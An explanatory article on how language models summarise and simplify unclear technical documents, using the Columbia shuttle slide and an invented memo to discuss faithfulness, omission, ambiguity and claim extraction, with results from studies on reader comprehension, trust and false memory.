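# Using language models to summarise and rewrite unclear technical documents without misrepresenting them

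## What a faithful rewrite has to preserve

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a program that writes text in reply to instructions in ordinary language. People often give one a document that is hard to read, such as a paper, memo, test report or specification, and ask for a clearer version. Here, the source is the original document, and a rewrite is anything the model makes from it, whether a summary, a plain-language version or an edited draft. A rewrite is faithful if it agrees with its source. Someone who needs the rewrite to understand the source will find it hard to notice when the two disagree.

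People often ask language models to rework existing text at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts from Copilot's chat window in one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter asked for edits to text. Summarising was counted separately, in a category with planning and meetings that made up about 7% of prompts. The count excludes requests made on the page itself, such as for a summary of an e-mail thread in Outlook, so it probably understates summarising. ChatGPT is used in a similar way. In a 2025 study of its users, described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 40% of work-related messages were about writing, and about two-thirds of those asked for changes to existing text. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of this "writing" is really summarising documents, critiquing, translating,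 or cutting 1,000 words down to 800. None of these counts separates unclear technical documents from ordinary correspondence.

### Summary, simplification, paraphrase, editing

A request to "make this clearer" can mean several things, which differ mainly in what the model may leave out. A summary deliberately omits material to be shorter than its source. A simplification keeps the content but replaces the difficult wording. A paraphrase also keeps the content but puts it in different words, which need not be easier to read. Editing changes some of the author's sentences and keeps the rest, and the result usually appears under the author's name.

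In *Making complex text understandable*, Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) discuss a Google tool that simplifies web pages. They distinguish simplification, which should preserve meaning, detail and nuance, from summarisation, which may drop information, and explanation, which often adds it. This distinction is hard to maintain even in their own showcase passage, from a biomedical article, where the simplified version is clearer partly because it adds definitions of "emphysema" and "fibrosis".

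So the same omission can be an error in one task and acceptable in another. A simplified test report is wrong if it leaves out the one failed test. A two-line summary may not have room for that test and can omit it, unless the summary also contains the words "the tests passed". Leaving something out of a summary is acceptable only if what remains still means what it did before.

### How technical documents become unclear

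One slide from 2003 has most of the usual faults. A piece of insulating foam had struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and while the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the damage was dangerous. They briefed mission staff with slides from Boeing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted one of the slides in its August 2003 report, with comments by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information.

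The main claim is at the bottom, where the engineers give the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 for the test data behind their damage model. Readers have to divide the two to learn that the foam was 640 times as large as anything in the tests (later analysis put it at 400). The title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", refers to the choice of test models, though it sounds like reassurance about the damage.

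The slide is also vague about how strong its claims are. It uses "significant" and "significantly" five times, with meanings that, by Tufte's reading, range from a detectable effect in a calibration study to damage that kills everyone aboard. It doesn't define "SOFI" (spray-on foam insulation) or "Crater" (the damage model), terms the engineers knew but a senior manager might not. In the phrase "it is possible", "it" refers to damage to the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. The Board found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide and not realise that it concerned a threat to life. People wrote the slide without a language model, then condensed a 40-minute briefing into a three-minute item for the managers in charge of the mission.

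Unclear reference deserves more attention than it usually gets, because readers tend not to notice it. Ezzini, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *TAPHSIR*, had two trained annotators interpret 737 pronouns in 22 industrial specifications from fields such as railways, medicine and defence. They counted 342 of the pronouns as ambiguous. In about 87% of those cases, each annotator was confident of a reading, but the two readings differed. The annotators came from outside the projects, and an engineer on the inside might have known which reading was right, but outsiders are also the people likely to ask a model for a plain version. If the model settles on one reading, as each annotator did, someone who sees only the rewrite cannot tell that the original allowed another.

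Documents also contradict themselves. *The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019) attributes the surprising number of contradictions in working requirements documents to long drafting by many different people. Some are tiny. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a haemodialysis specification with air-detection thresholds for "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so a flow of exactly 200 mL/min falls under both. The study's software translated each of the specification's 64 requirements into formal logic five times and used a solver to test whether the translations agreed. The translations of 12 requirements disagreed. After the software reworded the unclear ones, all the translations agreed. This shows that the new wording has a single reading, but only the specification's writers could confirm that it is the one they intended.

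A faithful rewrite also has to preserve the gaps where the author left a decision unstated. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, collected 660 descriptions of research methods, each with one omission, ambiguity or inconsistency that could lead two competent programmers to build materially different things. In 163 of them the gap was real and had stopped someone who was trying to use or reproduce published work. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 9.6% at finding the real gaps unaided. Once the researchers told it what the gap was, it scored 80.6% at asking the right question or pointing to the right place to look. The 9.6% is a strict measure, because the model also had to put each gap in the correct category. When the researchers removed that requirement on a sample of 50, the model found 40%.

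They also had the model write a specification from each of 50 research-method descriptions that had real gaps, without telling it what was missing. Human judges considered only 14% of the results ready to implement, against 98% when the model had the missing information. The model usually left the gaps unfilled rather than inventing answers, and the judges found unsupported assumptions in only 6% of the specifications written without the missing information. The finding may not apply to other kinds of document, such as office memos, but it suggests that asking a model for clarity won't reliably reveal gaps in the source.

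### The buffer memo

The following memo is invented. A staging run is a trial on a test copy of a system, and a timeout is a request that the system does not answer in the time allowed.

> In the three staging runs timeouts were down by something like 40% with the new buffer on (30, 24 and 36 per thousand requests, against 50 before), though run 2 had the older firmware so it may not count. Priya thinks it is the cache. It should be on for the larger customers before the March release, if load is similar.

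Here is a tempting rewrite, also invented:

> The new buffer cuts timeouts by 40% and should be enabled for larger customers before the March release.

The rewrite is clearer, and most people would rather receive it. It no longer means the same thing.

### How a model produces a rewrite

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the instructions, the source and whatever it has written so far, and a likely token comes next. For a source s (with the instructions) and a rewrite made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole rewrite is

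p(w₁…wₙ | s) = p(w₁ | s) × p(w₂ | w₁, s) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁, s).

Those probabilities depend on both the source and what the model learned in training from an enormous amount of other people's text. The formula doesn't require each sentence of the rewrite to match a passage of the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this point in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* about the summarisers of the time, which were trained to predict the words of a reference summary and not necessarily to be faithful. Developers have since added training that rewards the quality of the whole answer. A user can also tell a model to check its own draft, but the model generates the check in the same way as it generated the draft.

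### The terms, with examples

| Term | Meaning | Example, using the buffer memo |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that can be true or false by itself, with its scope, its expressed certainty and the person who makes it | "Run 2 had the older firmware" |
| Scope | The cases that a claim covers | "In the three staging runs" |
| Expressed certainty | How sure the author sounds | "It may not count", as against "it does not count" |
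| Attribution | The link between a claim and the person who makes it | "Priya thinks" |
| Faithfulness | Agreement between a rewrite and its source, whether or not the source is right | "In Priya's opinion it is the cache" is faithful even if Priya is mistaken |
| Factuality | Agreement between a text and the world | "Run 2 had the older firmware" is factual only if it really did |
| Omission | A claim or qualification in the source that the rewrite leaves out | A version with no mention of the firmware |
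| Unsupported statement | A statement in the rewrite that the source neither makes nor implies | "Several customers have complained about timeouts" |

Most sentences contain more than one claim, so it is better to compare a rewrite with a numbered list of the source's claims than with the source's paragraphs. *VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks clinical text against patients' records, uses "atomic" claims, each a phrase or sentence that makes a single assertion and can't be broken into simpler ones. Hypotheses count as claims as well as findings, which matters in technical writing because much of the content is conjecture.

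Researchers often call an unsupported statement a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not there. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, contains an extrinsic one. Paraphrases and statements that a reader could properly infer from the source do not count as hallucinations.

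### Faithful is not the same as true

In one example from VeriFact's instructions, a sentence gives 1968 as the year Einstein won the Nobel Prize, but he received the 1921 prize. A faithful rewrite would keep the false date, because changing it to 1921 would attribute to the author a claim they didn't make. For most purposes, it is best to keep the author's date and flag the error outside the rewrite, so that readers don't mistake the correction for the author's words.

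True additions are harder to spot than false ones. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly added "2016" from what it had learned in training. They favoured such additions when they are correct and improve the summary, though they acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this. Their position is reasonable for news summaries, but readers of a technical document may act on it and hold its author to it. If a model turns "the March release" into a release with a year and a version number, those details may well be right, but the reader will assume they came from someone who knew.

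Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give this middle ground a definition. Let D be the source, E outside knowledge about the world, and s a sentence of the rewrite, and write D ⊨ s for "D implies s". Then:

- s has support if D ⊨ s. The support is explicit if the source contains an equivalent for every event, relation or state in s, and implicit if the reader has to infer something.
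- s contradicts the source if D ⊨ not-s.
- s is "out-dependent" if D alone does not imply it but D and E together do.
- s is fabricated if it does not contradict D and even D and E together do not imply it.

In their example of an out-dependent sentence, an article mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows golf will recognise this as a paraphrase, but anyone else has to look it up. About 9% of the summary sentences they examined were of this kind. Technical documents contain many terms that need the same kind of outside knowledge. Spelling out "SOFI" as spray-on foam insulation is correct, but those words are nowhere on the slide. A good simplification needs additions like this, so the rewrite should mark them as additions.

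Whether a rewrite is faithful can depend on how one reads it. Ding and colleagues quote a summary in which a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) proposes to filter out such cases before anyone judges faithfulness, so that evaluators do not lose marks for choosing one plausible reading over another. That is a fair way to run a test, but for a person who has to act on the rewrite, the ambiguity is itself a fault, and the remedy is to reword the sentence.

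A rewriter cannot resolve ambiguity in the source by rewording it. If a sentence has two readings and nothing else in the document shows which one the author meant, a rewrite that gives only one makes a claim the source does not support. The rewriter can instead give both readings or ask the author. Benchmarks don't help much in estimating how often models do either. Ding and colleagues, for instance, removed self-contradictory documents from their collection before they started, which makes the labels cleaner but excludes some of the documents that people most need help with.

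## Whether a machine rewrite helps its readers

A model can rewrite a document in seconds, so the decision to use the rewrite depends on whether readers understand it better than the source and how its errors affect them. Researchers have tested both, though mostly with short texts and models that are now outdated.

### Google's comprehension trial

The largest test is a randomised trial at Google, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 4,563 people to read short passages, some in the original wording and some simplified by a model built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. To lose as little content as possible, they had other models revise the simplifying model's instructions over 824 rounds, scoring each version for readability and for errors against the source.

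The 31 passages came from six subject areas: biomedical articles, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computer science. Each participant read passages from one area, and the team excluded anyone educated in it. One group read the originals, one read the simplified versions and one read both, and all three could see the text while they answered questions. Three more groups read the same material but could not look back at it. The researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions for each passage, with five options each, before they saw any of the rewrites.

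When people could look at the text while answering, those who read the originals got 44.3% of the questions right and those who read the simplified versions got 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Guessing would score 20%, so the originals were hard to understand, and readers of the simplified versions still got more than half the questions wrong. When people couldn't look back at the text, scores fell by up to 9 points, but the gain stayed at about 4.

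Most of the benefit was in the biomedical passages, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The other two groups, biology and literature/philosophy, can't have gained much. The overall gain was 3.9 points, so if the six groups were about the same size, these two must have averaged slightly below zero. The improvement also tended to be larger on questions that readers of the originals found hardest, and was 38 points on one biomedical question. A likely explanation is that simplification helps most when unfamiliar vocabulary is what stops the reader.

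Readers of the simplified versions also rated their confidence in their answers 0.24 higher and the ease of the questions 0.33 higher, on scales from −2 to 2. Confidence rose in more subject areas than accuracy did, including biology and literature and philosophy, so a clear rewrite can make readers more confident without making their answers more accurate.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a badly written memo. The passages were difficult, but most had been edited, since they came from sources such as PubMed Central, Project Gutenberg and Wikinews. They were also short, because in a pilot study with long texts people seemed to search for the answers instead of trying to understand what they read. The trial is therefore good evidence about laypeople reading a difficult paragraph, but much weaker evidence about engineers reading a muddled 40-page specification in their own field.

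Multiple-choice questions also test only the claims that somebody thought to ask about, and this weakness matters more for faithfulness. If a passage makes fifteen claims and two questions each test a different one, a rewrite could drop a caveat from any of the other thirteen without changing anyone's score. Dropping the caveat might even raise scores by leaving less to read.

The buffer memo shows how this could happen. People who had read only the tempting rewrite ("The new buffer cuts timeouts by 40%…") would probably do better on the question "By how much did timeouts fall in the tests?" than people who had read the memo, who have to find the answer among three figures and a remark about firmware. But they could not answer "Which run may not count?", because the rewrite leaves that out. Free-text answers might reveal more of these omissions, but when Google's team tried them in a pilot,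 many participants wrote too little to be useful.

### Comparisons with human writers

Often the alternative to a machine rewrite is one by a person, who also makes mistakes. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, requires its authors to include a summary for laypeople, but these summaries are often hard to read. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) examined whether a model could write them as well as researchers do. It used a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case one point on a ten-point scale.

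The researchers had ChatGPT-4o write summaries of 18 recent reviews from their abstracts. Thirteen assessors rated these and the 18 published, human-written summaries without knowing which ones ChatGPT had written. Eleven were laypeople, and the other two, both co-authors of the study, belonged to a Cochrane editorial group. ChatGPT's summaries had higher median scores than the human ones for information (9 against 8), readability (10 against 8) and level of detail (9 against 8). The assessors thought 64% of ChatGPT's summaries were good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36% of the human ones.

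The two editorial members also marked every summary against a checklist based on Cochrane's guidance. One item was whether the summary sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence, which a rewrite easily loses. ChatGPT's summaries passed in 64% of assessments and the researchers' in 36%. (These figures match the ones for submission by coincidence.) The model did better than the researchers on this item but still failed it in more than a third of assessments.

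These ratings measure how good a summary seemed, not whether each claim matched the review. They also depend on a prompt that the researchers revised until ChatGPT stopped inventing, omitting or altering content. A simple request such as "make this simpler" may not produce summaries as good. Other comparisons have favoured people. Model summaries overgeneralised more than the expert digests in NEJM Journal Watch, and an Argentine study found the content of ChatGPT's plain-language summaries inadequate. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues suspect that their result differs from the Argentine one because their prompt was longer.

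Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report a far wider gap in the model's favour for cancer research. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* rated model-written summaries 88.9% faithful and human-written ones 61.6%. Models split each summary into separate statements, and five models then judged whether the title and abstract of the original paper supported each one.

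However, the models wrote scientific summaries of papers from a prostate cancer collection, while the people wrote summaries of different papers, in the PLOS and eLife journals, for the general public. Writers for the public add background on purpose. If they explain what chemotherapy does and the abstract doesn't, the explanation counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct and helpful. Stenzl and colleagues themselves think this probably accounts for much of the gap. A true result taken from the body of the paper would also count against a human writer if the abstract left it out.

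The judges are another problem, because all five were among the ten models that wrote the summaries. They agreed with one another moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Human experts who checked 631 of the statements agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.43. The model panel agreed with the experts rather well, at up to 0.67, but the analysis counted an expert's "partly ok" as "ok", and a finding that had lost its scope could easily be labelled "partly ok". The sample was also small, with 226 summaries, 105 of them from the models' collection.

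Even a perfect panel would miss omissions, because the score measures only whether the source supports the statements in the summary. A summary of the buffer memo that said only "Timeouts were down in the three staging runs" would score 100%. The comparison gives only a rough estimate that about one statement in ten lacked support when models from around 2024 summarised short abstracts. It isn't good evidence that human writers are less faithful.

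### Short summaries can be harder to read

A summary can be harder to read than the original, although people often ask for one because they assume that a shorter text will be easier. This happened in *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025), which gave five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 35,621 abstracts, mainly from biology and medicine. The models were asked for summaries about as long as the ones researchers had written in annotated bibliographies, where the average was 25 words.

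The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the years of American schooling that a reader needs. The researchers' summaries scored 15.3 and the abstracts 16.2, while the models' summaries ranged from 18.1 for Llama 4 to 23.8 for gpt-oss. Six other formulas gave similar results. The models wrote longer sentences than the researchers did, and most models exceeded the requested length. They also reused more of the abstract's words, which may have preserved its jargon.

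Such formulas mostly measure the lengths of words and sentences, and their scores can differ from readers' judgements. In the Cochrane trial, assessors found ChatGPT's summaries clearly more readable, yet the median on a related formula, Flesch reading ease, was 43 for both kinds of summary. Guidroz and colleagues built their own readability measure partly because changes in the Flesch-Kincaid score tracked human judgements poorly. So Lyu and Ke's numbers don't prove that people would struggle with the models' summaries.

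They do fit with a result from the cancer study, where the same ten models wrote two kinds of summary. On the Flesch scale, where higher is easier, the scientific summaries had a median of 24.1, about the same as the abstracts' 25.5, while the plain-language summaries reached 42.3. By this measure at least, the summaries were easier to read than the abstracts only when the models were asked for plain language. Someone who wants a text to be both short and easy to read should therefore ask for both.

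### When a clear summary is wrong

A September 2026 experiment, reported in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), tested how a wrong summary affects people who have already seen the event it describes. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the design. Participants watched an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian. The car approached a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-option questions. The researchers introduced the wrong sign themselves by editing summaries that a model had written.

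In an analysis of 328 people, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign. Only 44.8% of those who read a misleading one did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants generally remembered the video, since 96.6% of them correctly recalled whether it was day or night.

The gap of almost 39 points combines the harm from the wrong summary with any help from the right one, because everyone read one or the other. A two-option question also can't show whether the summary changed people's memories, since some may have forgotten the sign and relied on the text. For someone who has to act on a summary, though, the result is the same either way.

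Telling people that a machine had written the summary did not protect them from its errors. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the summary and others that a person had. The wrong sign misled both groups equally, and participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference. A note at the top of a rewrite saying "AI-generated, may contain errors" may therefore do little by itself to stop readers from believing its errors.

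This may carry over only partly to documents, because participants could not replay the video, whereas someone with a rewritten report can usually open the original. The error was also a single visual detail, stated flatly, whereas a reader never sees a caveat that the rewrite has dropped. The evidence for text is weaker. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people read articles first, and those who then read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than those who did not, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who discussed the articles with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories, which is a reason for caution when asking a model follow-up questions about a document.

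The problem may be worse with documents in one respect, though. The people in the video study had seen the accident, but a reader who could not follow the source has no understanding of their own that an error in the rewrite would contradict.

So the 44.8% figure should not be used as an estimate for documents. The experiment does support a narrower precaution. Someone who read the source yesterday should check a summary with the source open rather than from memory.

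### Trust in model-written summaries

Readers might still be safe if they could tell which summaries to trust. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested this with 69 people who had training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. Each of 150 research papers from before ChatGPT's release had three abstracts: the original, a version of it edited by a model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, small even for its time.

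Participants could not reliably tell which abstracts were human-written, although they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written entirely by the model lowest. Believing that a person had written an abstract also led them to rate it higher.

The trust ratings included the statement "Based on the abstract, I trust the research." The research behind all three versions was identical, so any difference in agreement came from the writing. A rewrite that raises trust helps an author whose good work was badly described, but it can mislead readers when the tests were weak. The buffer memo is a quick note about three trial runs, one of them doubtful, and its untidy prose gives readers a slight warning of that. A model that tidies the prose removes the warning, even if it keeps every claim.

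Readers may not notice how a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they trusted the reviews more, and they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as people ranked them that way. The study concerns everyday choices, not technical reading, but it suggests that feeling sceptical is a poor safeguard.

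### When a rewrite is worth its risk

None of these studies gives a general error rate that would settle the decision, so it has to be made for each document. Let b be the benefit of the rewrite, such as the time it saves after any checking. Let p be the probability that it contains an error that would change what the reader does, u the probability that nobody notices the error in time, and c the cost if nobody does. The rewrite is worth using if

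b > p × u × c.

The value of p depends largely on what the reader will do with the rewrite. Someone deciding whether to read a report needs only its subject and main finding, and most lost caveats won't change that decision. A reader who will set a limit, approve a design or quote a result also needs the scope and the stated level of certainty, so many more errors matter.

Keeping the source available affects u only if someone opens it, and forwarded summaries often arrive without a link to the original. The reader also has to understand the source well enough to compare it with the summary. Otherwise, somebody else has to do the checking.

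The loss from acting on an unnoticed error, c, can outweigh the time a rewrite saves. Suppose a rewrite saves ten minutes, but acting on an unnoticed error would waste 40 hours of work. Rewrites then save time on average only if fewer than one in 240 contains such an error. No study described here shows that models are that reliable, so the reader should check the claims that the decision depends on against the source, or read the source instead if that would be quicker.

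A manager who wants to know what the buffer memo is about can use the tempting rewrite and lose little. An engineer about to turn something on for the larger customers needs the doubt about run 2 and the condition about load. The memo is three sentences long, so the engineer should read the original and then ask its author what "it" refers to.

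## Extracting the claims from an unclear document

It helps to have the model write a claim list before it rewrites a long document. This is a numbered list of the source's claims, each tied to the words it comes from, so that the reader can compare the rewrite with the source one item at a time. Readers can check a rewrite of a three-sentence memo by rereading the memo, but a rewrite of a 40-page specification groups and reorders the material, which makes a missing caveat hard to notice.

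### The procedure

1. Give the model the whole document, including tables, footnotes and appendices.
2. Ask for a numbered claim list and no prose.
3. Have the model copy the exact source words next to each claim.
4. Have it record the scope of each claim, how certain the wording is, and who is speaking. "Not stated" is a valid entry.
5. Where a passage has more than one reading, have it list every reading and choose none.
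6. Send the author the questions that the document can't answer. Anything the author leaves unanswered stays open in the rewrite.

The model has to list the document's claims before it writes the summary, because a list made afterwards is likely to repeat the choices made in the summary. A reader can quickly check the words copied beside each claim by searching the document for them. If the search doesn't find them, the model has changed or invented them. Even accurately copied words may not support the claim, so someone also has to compare them with it.

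None of the studies described here tested these six steps as a whole. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested a similar system called Claimify, which breaks long answers into claims for fact-checking software. They judge a set of claims by three properties. Entailment means that if the source is true, the claims must be true. Coverage means the claims capture all the verifiable information in the source. Decontextualisation means each claim makes sense alone and keeps the meaning it had in the source.

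One test compared Claimify with three other claim-extraction methods, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers written by Microsoft Copilot. The source entailed 99% of Claimify's claims and between 89% and 99% of the others'. But VeriScore, which had the best entailment score of the other three, captured only 56% of the verifiable details, against 88% for Claimify. So a list of claims can be almost entirely supported by the source and still leave out nearly half of its verifiable details. GPT-4o also judged the results, though the researchers disagreed with only 5 of the 80 entailment labels they checked. A bigger reservation is that Copilot's answers are much tidier than most memos, so the results may not hold for unclear documents.

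Claimify's rules also need changing for this job. It discards recommendations, since nobody can fact-check them, and it discards a whole sentence if any part contains an ambiguity it can't resolve. Either rule would delete the last sentence of the buffer memo, which is probably the reason for the memo.

### How splitting changes the meaning

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, and also the claims that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. A workable rule is to split wherever a reader could accept one part and reject the other. Under this rule, the example becomes one claim about each state, and California's existence isn't listed separately.

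Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the connections between its parts. One paper includes the sentence that Miller "has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A careless split produces "Miller has been described as an architect", which a fact-checker could then confirm with a page about a Miller who designs buildings. In technical documents, it is most important to keep conditions, exceptions and reasons attached to their claims. If "the valve is safe below 60°C" becomes "the valve is safe" and "the limit is 60°C", both claims come from the source, but the first is dangerous because it leaves out the temperature limit.

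Making each claim readable alone can also misrepresent the source. In another of their examples, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim is clear, but it omits the context of electric vehicles, and he may oppose regulation of healthcare or AI.

"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims" tests whether missing context changes a claim's verdict, rather than asking people whether the claim has "enough" context. For each claim C, a model writes C_max, a version with as much context as possible, so that C_max implies C. The paper then searches for evidence on each version and compares the verdicts. If they differ, the missing context matters. They differed for about 12% of Claimify's claims, a slightly lower share than for the rival methods. Someone reading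 a memo can do a similar check without software by asking whether they would act differently if a claim had its context back.

Putting context back into a claim risks misrepresenting the source, because the model has to infer what the context is. Replacing "it" with "the buffer" makes a sentence readable alone, but also chooses a meaning for "it". Claimify has two practices worth copying. It puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that readers can see which words weren't in the source. It also spells out an abbreviation only if the surrounding text does.

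### The buffer memo in seven claims

Applied to the buffer memo, the procedure gives this list:

| | Claim | Source words | Scope | Certainty | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new buffer was on in three staging runs | "In the three staging runs … with the new buffer on" | Three staging runs | Stated flatly | Author |
| 2 | Timeouts were 30, 24 and 36 per thousand requests, against 50 before, or about 40% down | "down by something like 40% … (30, 24 and 36 per thousand requests, against 50 before)" | The same three runs | Counts exact, percentage approximate | Author |
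| 3 | Run 2 had the older firmware | "run 2 had the older firmware" | Run 2 | Stated flatly | Author |
| 4 | Run 2 may not count [because of claim 3] | "so it may not count" | Run 2 | Possible | Author |
| 5 | Priya thinks [the reason for the fall] is the cache | "Priya thinks it is the cache" | Not stated | Opinion | Priya |
| 6 | "It" should be on for the larger customers before the March release | "It should be on for the larger customers before the March release" | Larger customers | Depends on the meaning of "should" | Author |
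| 7 | [Claim 6 applies] only if load is similar | "if load is similar" | Not stated | A condition | Author |

Claim 7 limits claim 6 and isn't really a separate claim, and the note in brackets stops anyone from using claim 6 without it. Claim 4 likewise affects claim 2. If the runs had equal numbers of requests, the average over all three is 30 timeouts per thousand, which is 40% below 50. Without run 2, the average is 33, which is 34% below. A model can usefully calculate the 34%, but it belongs in a note because the memo doesn't contain it.

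The list also shows that the memo does not claim the buffer caused the fall in timeouts. It reports only that there were fewer timeouts "with the new buffer on", and claim 5 gives a colleague's different explanation.

Three words in the last sentence have two readings each:

- "It" may be the buffer, which is the subject of the memo, or the cache, which is the last thing mentioned.
- "Should" may be a recommendation to turn it on, or a prediction that it will be on by then, as in "the parcel should arrive by Friday".
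- "Similar" may mean that the customers' load is like the load in the staging runs, or that it stays roughly as it is now until March.

That makes eight combinations, and any fluent one-sentence version expresses only one of them. The author could show which one is meant by answering three questions. Do you mean the buffer or the cache? Are you asking us to turn it on, or expecting that it will be on? Similar to what?

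"Larger customers" is a different kind of problem because it lacks a threshold, rather than having a few possible readings. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about "low-budget" horror films whose answer depends on the cutoff for a low budget. Neither the question nor the article it came from included a figure, so an assistant has to ask for one or assume one.

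It helps to test vague words like these on particular cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures the ambiguity of a policy by asking a varied group of people whether it permits or prohibits each of several realistic cases, then averaging their disagreement. Two colleagues can do a small version of this by each deciding from the memo whether to go ahead with a customer who has one and a half times the load of the staging runs. If they disagree, the author needs to supply a number.

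### Whether models notice ambiguity

A model can list the readings of a passage only if it notices that there is more than one. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, tested this in five models with an ambiguous "it". Short dialogues mentioned, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, followed by the question "Why can it fly?", where "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. An answer counted as correct if it covered both, hedged, or asked which one the user meant. In English, GPT-4o answered correctly 81% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so less than 13% of the time.

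They then added an instruction to respond in simple language. The best model's average score over five languages was 70% without the instruction and 38% with it. GPT-4o hedged in 35% of its ordinary answers and fewer than 2% of its simple ones. These were toy dialogues and the models are old, but someone who asks for a plain version of a document is making much the same request. The results are a good reason to get the list of readings first and ask for plain language afterwards.

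Newer models still make the mistake of confidently choosing one meaning for an ambiguous phrase. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one question, a speaker announces a lot of backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me" or "leave it out". DeepSeek R1 answered confidently that the listener didn't want to hear it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the opposite answer just as confidently, mentioning the other meaning but dismissing it. The paper lists ambiguity and reference among the weaknesses of even the strongest models. However, it doesn't score ambiguity separately, and the people marking the answers could see which model had written each one.

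People are better than models at noticing ambiguity. In a pronoun test reported in *Correct-Detect* (2025), people's answers shifted about four times as much as the models' did when a sentence became ambiguous. But people don't always ask about an ambiguity they notice. In the conversations studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), where an "architect" gave a "builder" instructions, people hardly ever asked directly about an unclear reference, and the references they left unresolved caused confusion later.

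*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines ambiguous software requirements that a model has to turn into code. The researchers took 1,304 clearly described programming tasks and had a model write four ambiguous versions of each. One ambiguous version was "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" could mean the sorted list or the original. Only the first reading requires the program to return the elements in order.

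Each model wrote five programs for every description. On tasks from HumanEval, a standard coding test, two GPT-4 programs for the same description gave different test results 14% of the time when the description was clear and 28% of the time when it was ambiguous. A program can implement only one reading of a description, so a user who asks for a single program won't see that another might have been different.

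The study also found that ambiguity made the programs fail more tests, but this is weaker evidence because the tests still checked for the original meaning even where the new description no longer conveyed it. One ambiguous description says "the product of the digits", but the original task used only the odd digits, so a human programmer would fail those tests too.

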